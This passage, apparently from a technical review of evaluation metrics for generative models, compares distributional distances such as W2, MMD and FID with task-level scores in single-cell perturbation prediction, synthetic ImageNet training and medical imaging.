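With simulated data, an evaluator can compare whole trajectories. In *Relative Entropy Estimation in Function Space*, Wang, Nepote and colleagues (2026) estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted distributions of trajectories. In one simulation, two methods produced snapshots close to the true ones but clearly different trajectories, and the divergence detected the difference. The paper also reports that five common snapshot metrics, including W1, W2 and MMD, often ranked methods inconsistently.

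### Pooled conditions

An evaluator can also create an identification problem by discarding information in the data, such as which drug each cell received. Suppose drug A raises a gene's activity by 1 in every cell, drug B lowers it by 1, and the experiment has the same number of cells for each drug. A model generates the right values but shuffles them between the drugs, so for each drug, half of its cells show a change of +1 and half show −1.

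If the evaluator pools the cells from both drugs, the real and generated data are identical, so W2 and MMD are zero. But the model predicts an average effect of 0 for each drug, although the true effects are +1 and −1. A model that swapped the drugs completely would also score zero, and anyone using its predictions to choose between them would always choose the wrong one.

The pooled distribution does not identify the effect of either drug, but the labelled data do. Computing W2 separately for each drug gives 2 for the swapped model and √2 ≈ 1.41 for the shuffled model, because half of the shuffled model's cells have to move by 2. Including the label in the joint distribution would also reveal the error, if the metric gives the label enough weight.

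Scoring each condition separately leaves fewer cells for each comparison. An experiment with 10,000 cells spread evenly over 100 drugs has only 100 cells per drug. For a given distribution, the sampling floor of the biased squared MMD is 100 times higher with 100 cells than with 10,000, so each condition needs its own fresh-sample baseline. Averaging over conditions can also hide a complete failure on one drug if the other 99 predictions are good.

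The problem can also occur within a single condition. If a drug raises a gene's expression in one cell type and lowers it in another, a model can match the overall distribution of treated cells while assigning the two responses to the wrong types. A user who needs each type's response has to compute the distance separately for each type.

### Testing on held-out interventions

Distributional metrics can still test a causal prediction directly if the evaluator holds back all the data from one intervention, uses the model to predict the resulting distribution, and compares the prediction with the measured cells. A small distance is then evidence that the model is right about that intervention, subject to the usual limits on what a small distance guarantees.

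von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*, study when the training data determine such a prediction. They assume that each intervention shifts the cells by a fixed amount in some hidden space, and that the shifts from combined interventions add up. Suppose researchers have data on untreated cells and on cells with gene 1 or gene 2 switched off, and that these shift the cells by (1, 0) and (0, 1). The assumption then gives a shift of (1, 1) for switching off both. Under some further technical conditions, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that the training data identify the whole distribution for the combination.

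The same data do not constrain the effect of switching off gene 3. A model could match all the training distributions exactly and still predict any shift from switching it off. Held-out data on gene 3 would show whether the prediction was right, and held-out data on the combination would test whether the shifts add up.

Gowri and colleagues trained their model only on data from normally developing mouse embryos, then simulated the effects of altering genes. Many of the results agreed with known effects on development, including single-cell measurements taken after researchers switched off the gene Tbx5. This is some evidence for the model's causal assumptions, although success with one gene does not guarantee success with another.

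Even a perfect match on held-out interventions does not determine how a treatment affects individual cells. Suppose a gene's activity x follows a standard Gaussian in untreated cells and a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1 in treated cells. The treatment may have changed each x to x + 1, which raises the gene's activity in every cell. Or it may have changed each x to 1 − x, which produces the same treated population but lowers the activity in the 31% of cells that started above 0.5. Only measurements of the same cells before and after treatment could distinguish the two. Optimal transport gives x + 1 because it requires the least movement, so a researcher who relied on it would conclude that the treatment lowered the gene's activity in no cells, even if it had lowered it in 31% of them.

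## Predicting how cells respond to a treatment

Biologists measure how active a gene is by counting its RNA copies in a cell. To find out what the gene does, they can switch it off with the gene-editing tool CRISPR and see which other genes become more or less active. *PerturBench* (Wu, Nassar and colleagues, 2024) notes that testing all of the roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes would be too expensive, especially in combination and across many cell types. A model that predicted the results well would let a laboratory run only the most promising experiments.

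A model for this task takes a sample of untreated cells and the name of the gene to switch off (the knockout), and generates a sample of treated cells. An evaluator can compare the generated cells with real treated cells using W2 or MMD. But biologists usually want to know which genes are differentially expressed, and there may be only one or two among the fifty in a dataset.

### Scoring the recovery of genes

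Sextro and colleagues identify which genes respond to a treatment by comparing each gene's activity in treated and untreated cells. They use the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in the other. A gene counts as differentially expressed if its average activity changes by a factor of at least 1.15 in either direction and its p-value, corrected for the number of genes, is below 0.01.

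They run the same test on the model's cells and rank the genes that pass it by the size of the predicted change. At each position in this ranking, precision is the share of genes so far that really respond, and recall is the share of all responding genes found so far. The score, AUPRC, is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Suppose two of 50 genes respond and the model ranks them first and fourth. Precision is 1 at the first position and 2/4 at the fourth, so AUPRC is about 0.75.

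A perfect ranking of genes has an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of 1, and a ranking with no information has an AUPRC equal to the share of genes that respond. In *AUC-PR is a More Informative Metric for Assessing the Biological Relevance*, Zhu, Asiaee and colleagues (2025) proposed this score because R², the usual measure of fit, rewards models for the many genes that never change. They studied blood cells exposed to interferon beta, an immune signal. For one type of T cell, a model that predicted no change had an R² of 0.87, but its AUPRC was 0.004, no better than chance. A deep generative model, scGen, had a higher R² than linear regression (0.90 against 0.87) but recovered the responding genes less well (AUPRC of 0.55 against 0.62).

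A model can also predict nearly the same response whichever gene or drug it is given as input. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, a model that received no information about the drug and SAMS-VAE, a generative model that did, both had an error of 0.023 in average gene activity. Wu and colleagues therefore introduced a rank score, on which the model without drug information scored 0.50 and SAMS-VAE scored 0.17.

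Sextro and colleagues use a variant called the perturbation discrimination score (PDS). For each knockout, it compares the predicted average activity with the measured averages for all the knockouts. The score is the share of other knockouts whose measured average is closer to the prediction than the correct one is. If 6 of 24 others are closer, the score is 0.25. The best score is 0, and 0.5 is chance. Some papers, including *Lingshu-Cell* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), reverse the scale so that higher is better. Wu and colleagues' original metric instead compares one measured average with all the predicted ones.

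The third score, the magnitude ratio, asks whether the predicted effect is large enough. It divides the distance from the untreated cells to the predicted cells by the distance from the untreated cells to the real treated cells:

MR = d(untreated, predicted) / d(untreated, treated).

Sextro and colleagues use W2 for d. A perfect prediction scores 1 and the identity baseline scores 0. The ratio ignores direction, so a model that raises a gene by 1 when the real treatment lowers it by 1 can also score 1. This happened in *VCBench*, a benchmark of nine models in which Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed a similar ratio for drugs absent from the training data. The model with the ratio closest to 1 got the direction of change right for only about 49% of responding genes. Two other models got about 81% of directions right but predicted changes less than 30% of the real size.

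The sampling floor also affects the magnitude ratio. In Sextro and colleagues' simulated data, the identity baseline has a W2 of 17.61 and the fresh-sample baseline has a W2 of 9.82. If two untreated samples are about as far apart as two treated ones, a model that generated fresh untreated data would have a ratio of about 0.56 (9.82/17.61), even though it predicts no effect. The ratio can be near 0 only if the model returns the input cells almost unchanged.

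### Eight predictions for melanoma cells

Sextro and colleagues designed their study to test their own model, MapPFN, which first trains on simulated gene networks. Given the results of several knockouts in new cells, it predicts the results of others. A fine-tuned version also trains on real data.

They compared it with five earlier models. CPA compresses each cell into a short code, adds a learned treatment effect, and decodes the result. CondOT learns an optimal-transport map for each treatment. MFM and CellFlow learn velocities that carry untreated cells towards treated ones. STATE uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to process many cells at once.

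The melanoma dataset has about 218,000 cells and 248 knockouts, measured in three conditions: cells left alone, cells exposed to interferon gamma, and cells grown together with immune cells. For the main test, Sextro and colleagues held out a random half of the knockouts in the interferon condition and used the rest of the data for training. They kept 50 genes and sampled 200 cells for each combination of knockout and condition. They repeated this with five random splits.

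The table gives averages and standard deviations over the splits. The MMD values are squared, averaged over five Gaussian bandwidths and multiplied by 1,000. The W2 values are probably squared too, as they are for the simulated data.

| Prediction | W2 | MMD | PDS | Magnitude ratio | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPA | 15.97 ± 0.82 | 152.13 ± 46.92 | 0.49 ± 0.01 | 0.71 ± 0.07 | 0.03 ± 0.01 |
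| MFM | 20.75 ± 1.05 | 6.50 ± 0.46 | 0.11 ± 0.05 | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.46 ± 0.07 |
| STATE | 20.79 ± 0.83 | 7.39 ± 1.19 | 0.17 ± 0.18 | 0.95 ± 0.05 | 0.42 ± 0.23 |
| MapPFN, fine-tuned | 21.05 ± 0.62 | 6.57 ± 0.56 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.02 |
| CondOT | 22.19 ± 0.91 | 6.78 ± 0.33 | 0.06 ± 0.02 | 0.04 ± 0.00 | 0.41 ± 0.05 |
| MapPFN, simulated data only | 22.25 ± 1.33 | 63.34 ± 17.79 | 0.22 ± 0.04 | 1.01 ± 0.05 | 0.34 ± 0.07 |
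| CellFlow | 22.28 ± 0.59 | 6.80 ± 0.49 | 0.40 ± 0.02 | 0.02 ± 0.00 | 0.20 ± 0.06 |
| Identity baseline | 23.14 ± 0.64 | 7.38 ± 0.70 | 0.50 ± 0.01 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.03 ± 0.00 |
| Fresh-sample baseline | 7.66 ± 0.40 | 1.96 ± 0.10 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.82 ± 0.02 |

A laboratory that chose its model by W2 would pick CPA, which has the best score of any model by several standard deviations. But CPA recovers the responding genes no better than the identity baseline, and its PDS is at chance.

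Using MMD would have prevented this choice, because CPA's MMD is about 20 times that of the identity baseline, which predicts no change. But MMD barely separates STATE from the identity baseline (7.39 and 7.38), although their AUPRCs are 0.42 and 0.03. STATE's AUPRC varied a lot between splits, so its exact advantage is uncertain. The version of MapPFN trained only on simulated data has an MMD almost nine times that of the identity baseline, yet its AUPRC is 0.34, compared with the baseline's 0.03.

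CondOT and CellFlow have nearly the same W2 (22.19 and 22.28) and MMD (6.78 and 6.80), with differences far smaller than the standard deviations. Their task-level scores differ by several times the standard deviations. CondOT's AUPRC is about twice CellFlow's (0.41 against 0.20), and its PDS is much lower (0.06 against 0.40).

### Why CPA may have scored so well

CPA's predicted averages have a root mean squared error of 0.13 per gene, worse than the identity baseline's 0.11, so accurate averages do not explain its low W2. A more likely explanation is that CPA's predicted cells vary too little, which lowers W2 because predicting the mean scores well on this metric.

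CPA's magnitude ratio and MMD also fit this explanation. Cells bunched tightly near the centre of the data are fairly close to every population, treated or not. CPA's magnitude ratio of 0.71 puts its cells about 16.4 from the untreated cells (0.71 × 23.14), almost the same as their distance of 15.97 from the treated ones. Bunching would also explain the very high MMD, because under a narrow kernel the generated cells are much more similar to each other than real cells are. This explanation is inferred from the published scores, and measuring the spread of CPA's cells would show whether it is right.

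A W2 well below the fresh-sample baseline usually suggests too little variation, and CPA's 15.97 is far above the baseline of 7.66. But that baseline may be too low. The dataset averages only about 290 cells for each knockout in each condition, so two random draws of 200 from the same group would share about 138 cells, and W2 can match each shared cell to itself at zero distance. If Sextro and colleagues drew the two samples this way, a baseline from entirely separate cells could be around 20, and CPA's score would then be low enough to suggest too little variation. The overlap would also explain why no model comes near 7.66, even the one that recovers the genes best.

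CPA has done well in other comparisons. Wu and colleagues found it the best of three published models, on their rank score, at predicting the effects of drugs in new cell types. It also ranked in the top two of nine in one of Mao and colleagues' combined rankings. Its failure on melanoma could be specific to this dataset or to how Sextro and colleagues set up the model.

### How little of the distance concerns the task

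A short calculation shows why W2 separates the other models so poorly. The averages of treated and untreated melanoma cells differ by 0.11 per gene. Squaring this and adding it up over 50 genes gives about 0.6, compared with a total of 23.14. A model that corrected every average exactly, and changed nothing else about the untreated cells, would therefore lower the W2 in the table by only about 0.6. That is roughly one standard deviation of the identity baseline's score. (If the reported values are not squared, the improvement would be even smaller.)

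The list of responding genes depends mostly on those averages. MFM, STATE and fine-tuned MapPFN all beat the identity baseline by more than 2 on W2, so most of their advantage must come from the spread or shape of their generated populations.

The same calculation helps explain how CondOT can recover genes while hardly moving any cells. The identity baseline's AUPRC of 0.03 suggests that only about 3% of the 50 genes, or one or two, respond to a typical knockout. Lowering one gene's expression slightly in all 200 cells adds little to the distance, but a significance test can detect the change.

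One of those few genes may often be the gene that the researchers switched off. In the melanoma data, all 50 genes are knockout targets, and a model that is given the target could get a good AUPRC just by predicting lower expression of that gene. A score that leaves out the target would measure how well the model predicts the other genes. *DRIFT* (2026), which introduces another model of treated cells, excludes the targeted genes from its discrimination score.

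### Where the scores agree

CPA is responsible for much of the disagreement between W2 and AUPRC on melanoma. Across the seven models and the identity baseline, the rank correlation between performance on W2 and performance on AUPRC is only 0.35, but it rises to 0.89 without CPA. The same correlation for MMD and AUPRC is 0.68 with all eight included. These figures come from very few models, and many of the differences in W2 are within its error bars, so the agreement may be partly due to chance.

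The scores also agree when a change to a model has a large effect. Fine-tuning MapPFN on real data improved W2, MMD, PDS and AUPRC. When Sextro and colleagues skipped the training on simulated data, W2 rose from 21.05 to 24.34 and MMD from 6.57 to 52.33, while AUPRC fell from 0.62 to 0.09. When they removed the example experiments from the version trained only on simulated data, W2 nearly doubled, to 40.99, and AUPRC fell from 0.34 to 0.25.

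The agreement is weaker between good models. Sextro and colleagues repeated the test on the melanoma cells grown with immune cells. STATE had a slightly better W2 than fine-tuned MapPFN (16.47 ± 0.36 against 17.23 ± 0.37), but MapPFN had the higher AUPRC (0.62 ± 0.06 against 0.50 ± 0.07). The two models also ranked in opposite orders on W2 and AUPRC in the interferon condition.

### When predicting no change wins

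The second dataset has about 20,000 cells from a leukemia cell line and only 23 usable knockouts. Half of the knockouts were used for testing, so each split has only about a dozen and the error bars are wide.

| Prediction | W2 | MMD | PDS | Magnitude ratio | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPA | 16.64 ± 3.40 | 112.31 ± 29.79 | 0.51 ± 0.01 | 0.76 ± 0.28 | 0.11 ± 0.03 |
| STATE | 18.47 ± 4.34 | 12.25 ± 5.60 | 0.50 ± 0.01 | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 0.12 ± 0.04 |
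| CellFlow | 19.76 ± 4.52 | 12.99 ± 5.51 | 0.52 ± 0.02 | 0.04 ± 0.03 | 0.11 ± 0.04 |
| MapPFN, fine-tuned | 19.90 ± 4.37 | 12.89 ± 4.37 | 0.41 ± 0.06 | 0.96 ± 0.08 | 0.14 ± 0.05 |
| Identity baseline | 19.41 ± 4.36 | 11.63 ± 5.70 | 0.51 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.12 ± 0.04 |

The identity baseline has the lowest MMD of all the predictions, including CondOT, MFM and the version of MapPFN trained only on simulated data, which the table leaves out. MMD reflects gene recovery reasonably well here, because no model's AUPRC is clearly above the identity baseline's 0.12. The fresh-sample baseline reaches 0.86, so the data do contain the information needed to recover the genes. Only PDS gives some evidence that fine-tuned MapPFN learned anything about individual knockouts.

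CPA again ranks first on W2, although the error bars overlap. The magnitude ratio is also misleading. STATE has the same AUPRC as the identity baseline, even though its ratio of 0.87 is close to ideal. Fresh untreated cells would have a ratio of about 0.65 in this dataset (12.68/19.41), so much of STATE's 0.87 could be sampling noise.

The size of the treatment's effect probably matters a great deal. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* found that when the effect is weak, a model can get high scores for overall gene activity just by reproducing the untreated cells. Recovering the responding genes is harder, because their changes have to be distinguishable from noise.

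On Sextro and colleagues' simulated data, MFM and MapPFN have nearly the same W2 (13.73 ± 0.16 and 13.69 ± 0.05 over three training runs), and biological noise cannot explain the tie. Their magnitude ratios are 0.12 and 0.99. Sextro and colleagues correctly conclude that MFM hardly changes the input, but the gap between the ratios exaggerates the difference in what the two models learned about the effect. MFM moves the existing samples, whereas MapPFN generates new ones from noise, so MapPFN's ratio would be well above 0 even if it had learned nothing.

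PDS is better evidence that MapPFN is more accurate than MFM, with scores of 0.01 ± 0.01 for MapPFN and 0.09 ± 0.03 for MFM. MMD also separates them, at 4.28 ± 0.06 for MapPFN and 4.81 ± 0.19 for MFM. Only W2 did not show the difference in this case.

### Which genes the distance covers

The melanoma and leukemia distances covered 50 genes. Other researchers use thousands, or reduce the genes to a smaller number of coordinates, and readers can rarely tell which from the label "Wasserstein distance". *A Standardized Framework for Evaluating Gene Expression Generative Models* (Rubbi, Di Francesco and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 influential methods and found that no two used the same evaluation protocol.

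According to their table, nine of the 12 methods report squared error or R², eight report a Wasserstein distance, and six report a correlation. (Their text gives slightly higher counts for squared error or R² and for correlation.) One of the eight computes the Wasserstein distance directly on the genes, and the other seven compute it on 30, 50 or 100 principal components, the directions in which cells vary most. Only four of the 12 methods report a score restricted to responding genes, and only two of those four also report a distributional metric.

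Rubbi and colleagues computed the same distances in four ways between one set of generated cells and real cells from an experiment with 138 treatments.

| Coordinates | W2 | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 genes | 104.3 ± 0.3 | 0.65 ± 0.01 |
| 100 principal components | 53.8 ± 0.1 | 0.20 ± 0.00 |
| 50 principal components | 33.6 ± 0.1 | 0.09 ± 0.00 |
| 25 principal components | 17.2 ± 0.1 | 0.09 ± 0.00 |

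W2 falls by a factor of six from the top row to the bottom because dropping coordinates can only bring cells closer together. Halving the number of components from 50 to 25 halves W2 but leaves the energy distance unchanged at this precision. A reader who compared two papers without checking which coordinates each used could therefore mistake that difference for a large improvement. Rubbi and colleagues themselves misreport the value for 50 components as 17.2 in their text.

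This experiment used only one model, so it shows that the values change with the coordinates, but not that the rankings do. A constructed example shows that rankings can change too. Suppose a drug changes 20 genes out of 2,000 by 0.5 each. Model A predicts no change. Model B predicts those 20 genes exactly, but is off by 0.1 in each of the other 1,980. If both get everything else right, the true distances are:

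| Genes covered | W2, model A | W2, model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 2.24 | 4.45 |
| The 20 that respond | 2.24 | 0 |

The model that misses every responding gene ranks first when the distance is computed over all genes. Computing it over only the responding genes reverses the ranking, and the reversed ranking is more useful to a biologist who wants to find those genes.

However, if the evaluator picks the genes from the real data, the restricted distance doesn't penalize a model for wrongly changing other genes. Suppose model C predicts the 20 genes exactly but also changes 500 genes that the drug doesn't affect. Its distance over the 20 genes is zero, but most of the genes it predicts will respond are wrong. *DeMixPert* (2026), which introduces another model for predicting cell responses, computes Wasserstein and energy distances on the 100 genes that respond most in the real data.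 It also counts how many of those 100 are among the top 100 in the predicted cells. This count would be lower for a model like C if its false changes were large enough to push real responders out of the top 100.

The score also depends on which genes are counted as responding to the treatment. Rubbi and colleagues measured the correlation between predicted and real changes in gene activity under different rules for picking those genes. The correlation was 0.61 ± 0.07 for the 20 genes that changed most and 0.59 ± 0.02 for the top 100. A strict rule, which required activity to at least double or fall by at least half with a p-value below 0.01, kept about 15 genes per treatment and gave a lower and much less stable correlation of 0.51 ± 0.22.

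A treatment that changes a few otherwise quiet genes may barely appear in the principal components. Rubbi and colleagues still recommend computing the main distances on 50 components, because high-dimensional distances are noisy and slow to compute. They advise adding a second evaluation on the genes that respond to the treatment.

Evaluation methods still vary. *DRIFT* uses 50 components and a Sinkhorn distance strongly smoothed with ε = 1, whereas Sextro and colleagues use ε = 0.1. *PerturbCellRL* (2026), which trains existing generators further, reports sliced W1 on 1,000 genes. Zhang and colleagues compute a one-dimensional W1 for each gene and average the results when they generate untreated cells, but use scores such as AUPRC and PDS when they predict the effect of partly silencing a gene.

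### Training a model to minimise MMD

Mao and colleagues tested the effect of training a model to minimize MMD, rather than using MMD only to score finished models. They used PRNet, a neural network that predicts gene activity after drug treatment, on 2,000 genes in lung cancer cells. They tested its predictions for drugs that were absent from the training data.

PRNet's loss, the quantity that training minimises, was a mixture of two terms:

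loss = α · MSE + (1 − α) · c · MMD².

MSE is the squared error between individual predicted cells and sampled real ones. MMD² compares the populations of predicted and real cells for each drug, using Gaussian kernels with three bandwidths. The constant c puts the two terms on a similar scale. Mao and colleagues tried five values of α from 1 (only MSE) to 0 (only MMD), with three training runs for each, and kept everything else the same.

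Training on MMD alone instead of MSE alone improved some parts of the task and worsened another. Among the genes that actually responded, the share with the correct predicted direction of change rose from 79.3% to 88.0%, and the ranking of those genes by size of change also improved. But the overlap between the predicted and real lists of the top 50 responding genes fell from 14.4% to 4.4%, or from about seven genes to two. Picking 50 of the 2,000 genes at random would give an overlap of 2.5% on average, so the model trained on MMD alone was only slightly better than chance at finding the top genes.

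Direction and rank agreement improved, but overlap got worse. The first two scores evaluate the model's predictions for genes already known to respond in the real data, while overlap depends on whether the model can identify those genes itself. Training on MMD may have pushed the responding genes in the right direction but also changed many genes that should not have changed, and these may have displaced responding genes from the top of the model's list. The area under the precision–recall curve fell and the error in the average changes rose, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

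The experiment covers one model, one cell line and one split of the drugs. Mao and colleagues also used squared error to decide when to stop training, even for the runs trained on MMD, which may have put those runs at a disadvantage. The MMD-trained version would still be better for predicting whether a drug raises or lowers the expression of genes already on a candidate list, but squared error would be better for finding which genes the drug affects.

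## Synthetic images and records used in place of real data

Synthetic data is often used only to train or test something else. A hospital with few images of a rare disease may add synthetic ones before training a diagnostic classifier. An education researcher may develop an analysis on synthetic pupil records before running it on real ones. In such cases it is fairly easy to define usefulness as how well the classifier or analysis works on real data. Most studies that compare usefulness with a distributional metric use FID or distances between single columns, and few compute MMD or W2 on the data themselves.

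### Classifiers trained on generated photographs

In an influential early study, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) compared generative models on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. For each model, they replaced every training photograph with a generated picture of the same class. They trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on the generated pictures and tested it on real photographs ("train on synthetic, test on real"). They called its accuracy the classification accuracy score. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the classifier's first guess is correct, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right class is among its five best guesses.

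They tested BigGAN-deep, a GAN whose pictures looked nearly photographic, and two models that build pictures piece by piece, VQ-VAE-2 and HAM.

| Training pictures | Width in pixels | FID | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 256 | 2.47 | 73.09% | 91.47% |
| BigGAN-deep | 256 | 11.78 | 42.65% | 65.92% |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 256 | 38.05 | 54.83% | 77.59% |
| Real | 128 | 1.61 | 68.82% | 88.79% |
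| BigGAN-deep | 128 | 4.22 | 40.64% | 64.44% |
| HAM | 128 | 46.05 | 54.05% | 77.33% |

At both 128 and 256 pixels, the model with the much better FID produced the worse classifier. Training on BigGAN-deep's 256-pixel images instead of real photographs cut top-1 accuracy by 41.6% and top-5 accuracy by 27.9%. The paper's abstract swaps these two figures. BigGAN-deep's FID was almost three times as high at 256 pixels as at 128, but classifier accuracy was nearly the same.

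A classifier trained on BigGAN-deep images recognised none of the real balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas. A classifier trained on VQ-VAE-2 images had no class with zero accuracy, and it was more accurate than the BigGAN-deep classifier in 87.6% of classes.

FID might be unfair to models that aren't GANs, so Ravuri and Vinyals also compared BigGAN-deep with itself, varying how tightly its random inputs were restricted to typical values. Tighter restriction gives better-looking but less varied pictures. Across these settings, the correlation between FID and top-1 accuracy was 0.16. If FID predicted accuracy well, the correlation would be strongly negative, because lower FID is supposed to be better. The two settings that produced the best classifiers had rather poor FIDs.

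Adding BigGAN-deep's least varied images to the real images improved top-5 accuracy by 0.2%, but every other set of generated images reduced accuracy.

Later generators did much better on this test. In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023), Azizi and colleagues adapted a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise in many small steps, to ImageNet. A classifier trained on their 256-pixel images reached 64.96% top-1 accuracy, only about eight points below one trained on real photographs. The images also had a very good FID of 1.76. FID and classification accuracy therefore both improved a lot between 2019 and 2023, even though FID had ranked the 2019 models in the wrong order.

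*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen open, general-purpose text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025, using 200 ImageNet classes and 500 pictures per class. Classifiers trained on pictures from newer models were less accurate on real photographs. Accuracy also tended to be lower for models that scored higher on two standard tests of how well pictures match their prompts.

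The newer models follow prompts better and make more attractive pictures, but they weren't built to reproduce ImageNet. Given only a class name, they tend to produce a narrow range of polished pictures. Prompts that described real training photographs in detail improved accuracy, but writing such prompts requires real photographs.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues detected this narrowing with a distributional measure called coverage, the share of real pictures that have at least one generated picture close by. They measured density separately, which counts how many generated pictures fall near real ones. A model that produces thousands of similar, realistic pictures can have high density and low coverage. A distance such as FID combines realism and variety in one number, so a gain in realism can hide a loss of variety.

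### What the feature network can see

Inception learned its features by sorting photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so FID may largely ignore damage that has little bearing on the class.

In *Rethinking FID* (2024), Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues showed that FID can improve when images get worse. They used Muse, a text-to-image model that represents an image as a grid of codes, each standing for a small patch. They replaced each code with a random one with probability 0.2 and rebuilt the images, which looked clearly worse. FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02, while CMMD, which uses features from CLIP instead of Inception, worsened from 0.721 to 1.190.

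The same disagreement appeared with pictures that had not been deliberately damaged, when human raters compared the full Muse model's output with that of a version that stopped refining its pictures early.

| Measure | Full model | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons that raters preferred | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |

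Only CMMD matched the raters' judgments. KID is also an MMD, but it uses Inception features and gave the same wrong result as FID. This suggests that the features caused most of the problem, although KID and CMMD also use different kernels. The experiment concerns how images look, so it does not show that CMMD predicts how useful they are for training.

*When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites earlier work that found FID depends on how well the generated pictures match ImageNet's mix of classes, which can mislead researchers who work on other subjects, such as human faces. FID also depends on the set of real pictures used for comparison. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) found that spending more computation on each picture made it visibly sharper but worsened FID on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Across six datasets, how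 tightly the real pictures' features clustered helped explain whether FID improved as the generated pictures did. They recommend FID mainly for tightly clustered datasets.

A developer can also lower FID directly. *FeaTok* (2026) reports that further training on Inception features cut a generator's FID from 3.31 to 0.81 without producing the best pictures. Real ImageNet validation photographs have an FID of 1.68 against the training set, so by this measure the generator's images were closer to the training photographs than the validation photographs were.

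*What FID Hides* (2026) started with images of random noise and adjusted them until the mean and covariance of their Inception features matched those of 2,500 real pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. The adjusted images had an FID of 0.003, while a separate sample of 2,500 real pictures had an FID of 19.51. Comparing the two scores reveals that the adjusted images were fitted to the metric, since they scored far lower than real pictures did.

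Distances between features can still disagree when a better feature network is used. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) computed the same Fréchet distance with features from DINOv2, a newer network trained on unlabelled images. Priming-L scored better than another generator, DiT-XL/2, on this distance, although DiT-XL/2 was better on separate measures of realism (58.00 against 60.66, lower is better) and coverage (53.91 against 54.09). The difference in coverage is very small, and because those two measures are also distances between features, the example doesn't show which metric would better identify useful training data.

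### Medical images

Medical scans look very different from ImageNet photographs, and people who use scans often want to train a classifier or a segmentation network, which outlines structures in a scan. *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven metrics with performance on two such tasks, using retinal images.

The first task was to recognise glaucoma serious enough for referral. The training set had 78,537 photographs of eyes without it and only 2,616 of eyes with it, so Wu and colleagues generated 75,921 images of the rarer class to balance the two. They used ten versions of StyleGAN3, saved at different points in training, and seven versions of Medfusion, a diffusion model, with different numbers of denoising steps. For each version, they trained two classifiers and averaged their F1 scores on real test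 photographs. F1 combines the share of glaucoma cases found with the share of glaucoma diagnoses that are correct.

The second task was to outline three layers in cross-sectional scans of the retina. Only 50 real scans were available for training and 50 for testing. Seven versions of another diffusion model each produced 200 scans from sketches of the layers. Wu and colleagues trained two segmentation networks on these scans and measured how much the predicted layers overlapped the true ones, using the Dice score, which is 1 for perfect overlap.

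Four of the seven metrics were Fréchet distances: standard FID, a version that resizes images more carefully, and two versions that use features from CLIP and from RETFound, a network trained on retinal images. The other three were KID, CMMD and a measure based on the likelihood of the features.

The table gives Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Here −1 means the metric ordered every pair of versions correctly, and +1 means it ordered every pair incorrectly.

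| Generator | Versions | τ for FID | Range over the seven metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN3, glaucoma | 10 | 0.69 | 0.64 to 0.69 |
| Medfusion, glaucoma | 7 | −0.24 | −0.43 to −0.24 |
| Diffusion model, retinal layers | 7 | −0.14 | −0.33 to −0.05 |

For StyleGAN3, a τ of 0.69 means that in 38 of the 45 pairs of versions, the one with the worse FID gave the better classifiers. The versions differed widely in quality as measured by FID, which fell from 176 for the first to 17 for the last. Wu and colleagues suggest that the versions with better FID may produce less varied pictures, or too few difficult cases, but they did not establish the cause. All ten versions came from training one kind of model on one dataset, so other GANs may behave differently.

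The results for the diffusion models are weaker evidence against the metrics. All the correlations have the right sign, but none is statistically significant. With only seven versions, a metric would have to order at least 18 of the 21 pairs correctly to reach significance at the 5% level, so the experiment can't distinguish a useless metric from a moderately useful one.

Adding more metrics would not have helped much, because the metrics agreed closely with each other. τ was above 0.5 in 62 of 63 pairwise comparisons. A researcher who reported all seven metrics might take their agreement as confirmation, even for StyleGAN3, where all seven were wrong. The network trained on retinal images did no better than the others.

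Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics that Matter*, tested which errors different metrics detect in brain scans. They damaged real scans in known ways and computed FID, KID, MMD, a sliced Wasserstein distance and about a dozen other measures. For the task score, they used existing networks that outline tumours or blood vessels. Generated scans have no correct outlines to compare with, so a second network estimated the Dice score.

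| Change to the real scans | FID, KID and MMD | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring the edges of tumours | Almost unchanged | 0.948 to 0.845 |
| Strong noise of a kind typical in MRI | Much worse | 0.907 to 0.451 |
| Strong Gaussian noise | Much worse | 0.907 to 0.799 |
| Removing the rarest type of artery | Better | 0.907 to 0.904 |
| Replacing 45% of scans with training scans | Better | 0.907 to 0.909 |

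Blurred tumour edges could mislead a surgeon or a radiotherapist, but they take up little of each scan and barely affected the metrics. The two kinds of noise affected the metrics similarly but the task very differently.

The last two rows show the limits of this task score. It measures how well an existing network outlines the vessels in a set of scans, not how well a network would perform after training on them. A data set without the rarest type of artery would be poor training data, but it can still score well because the existing network can outline the vessels in every remaining scan.

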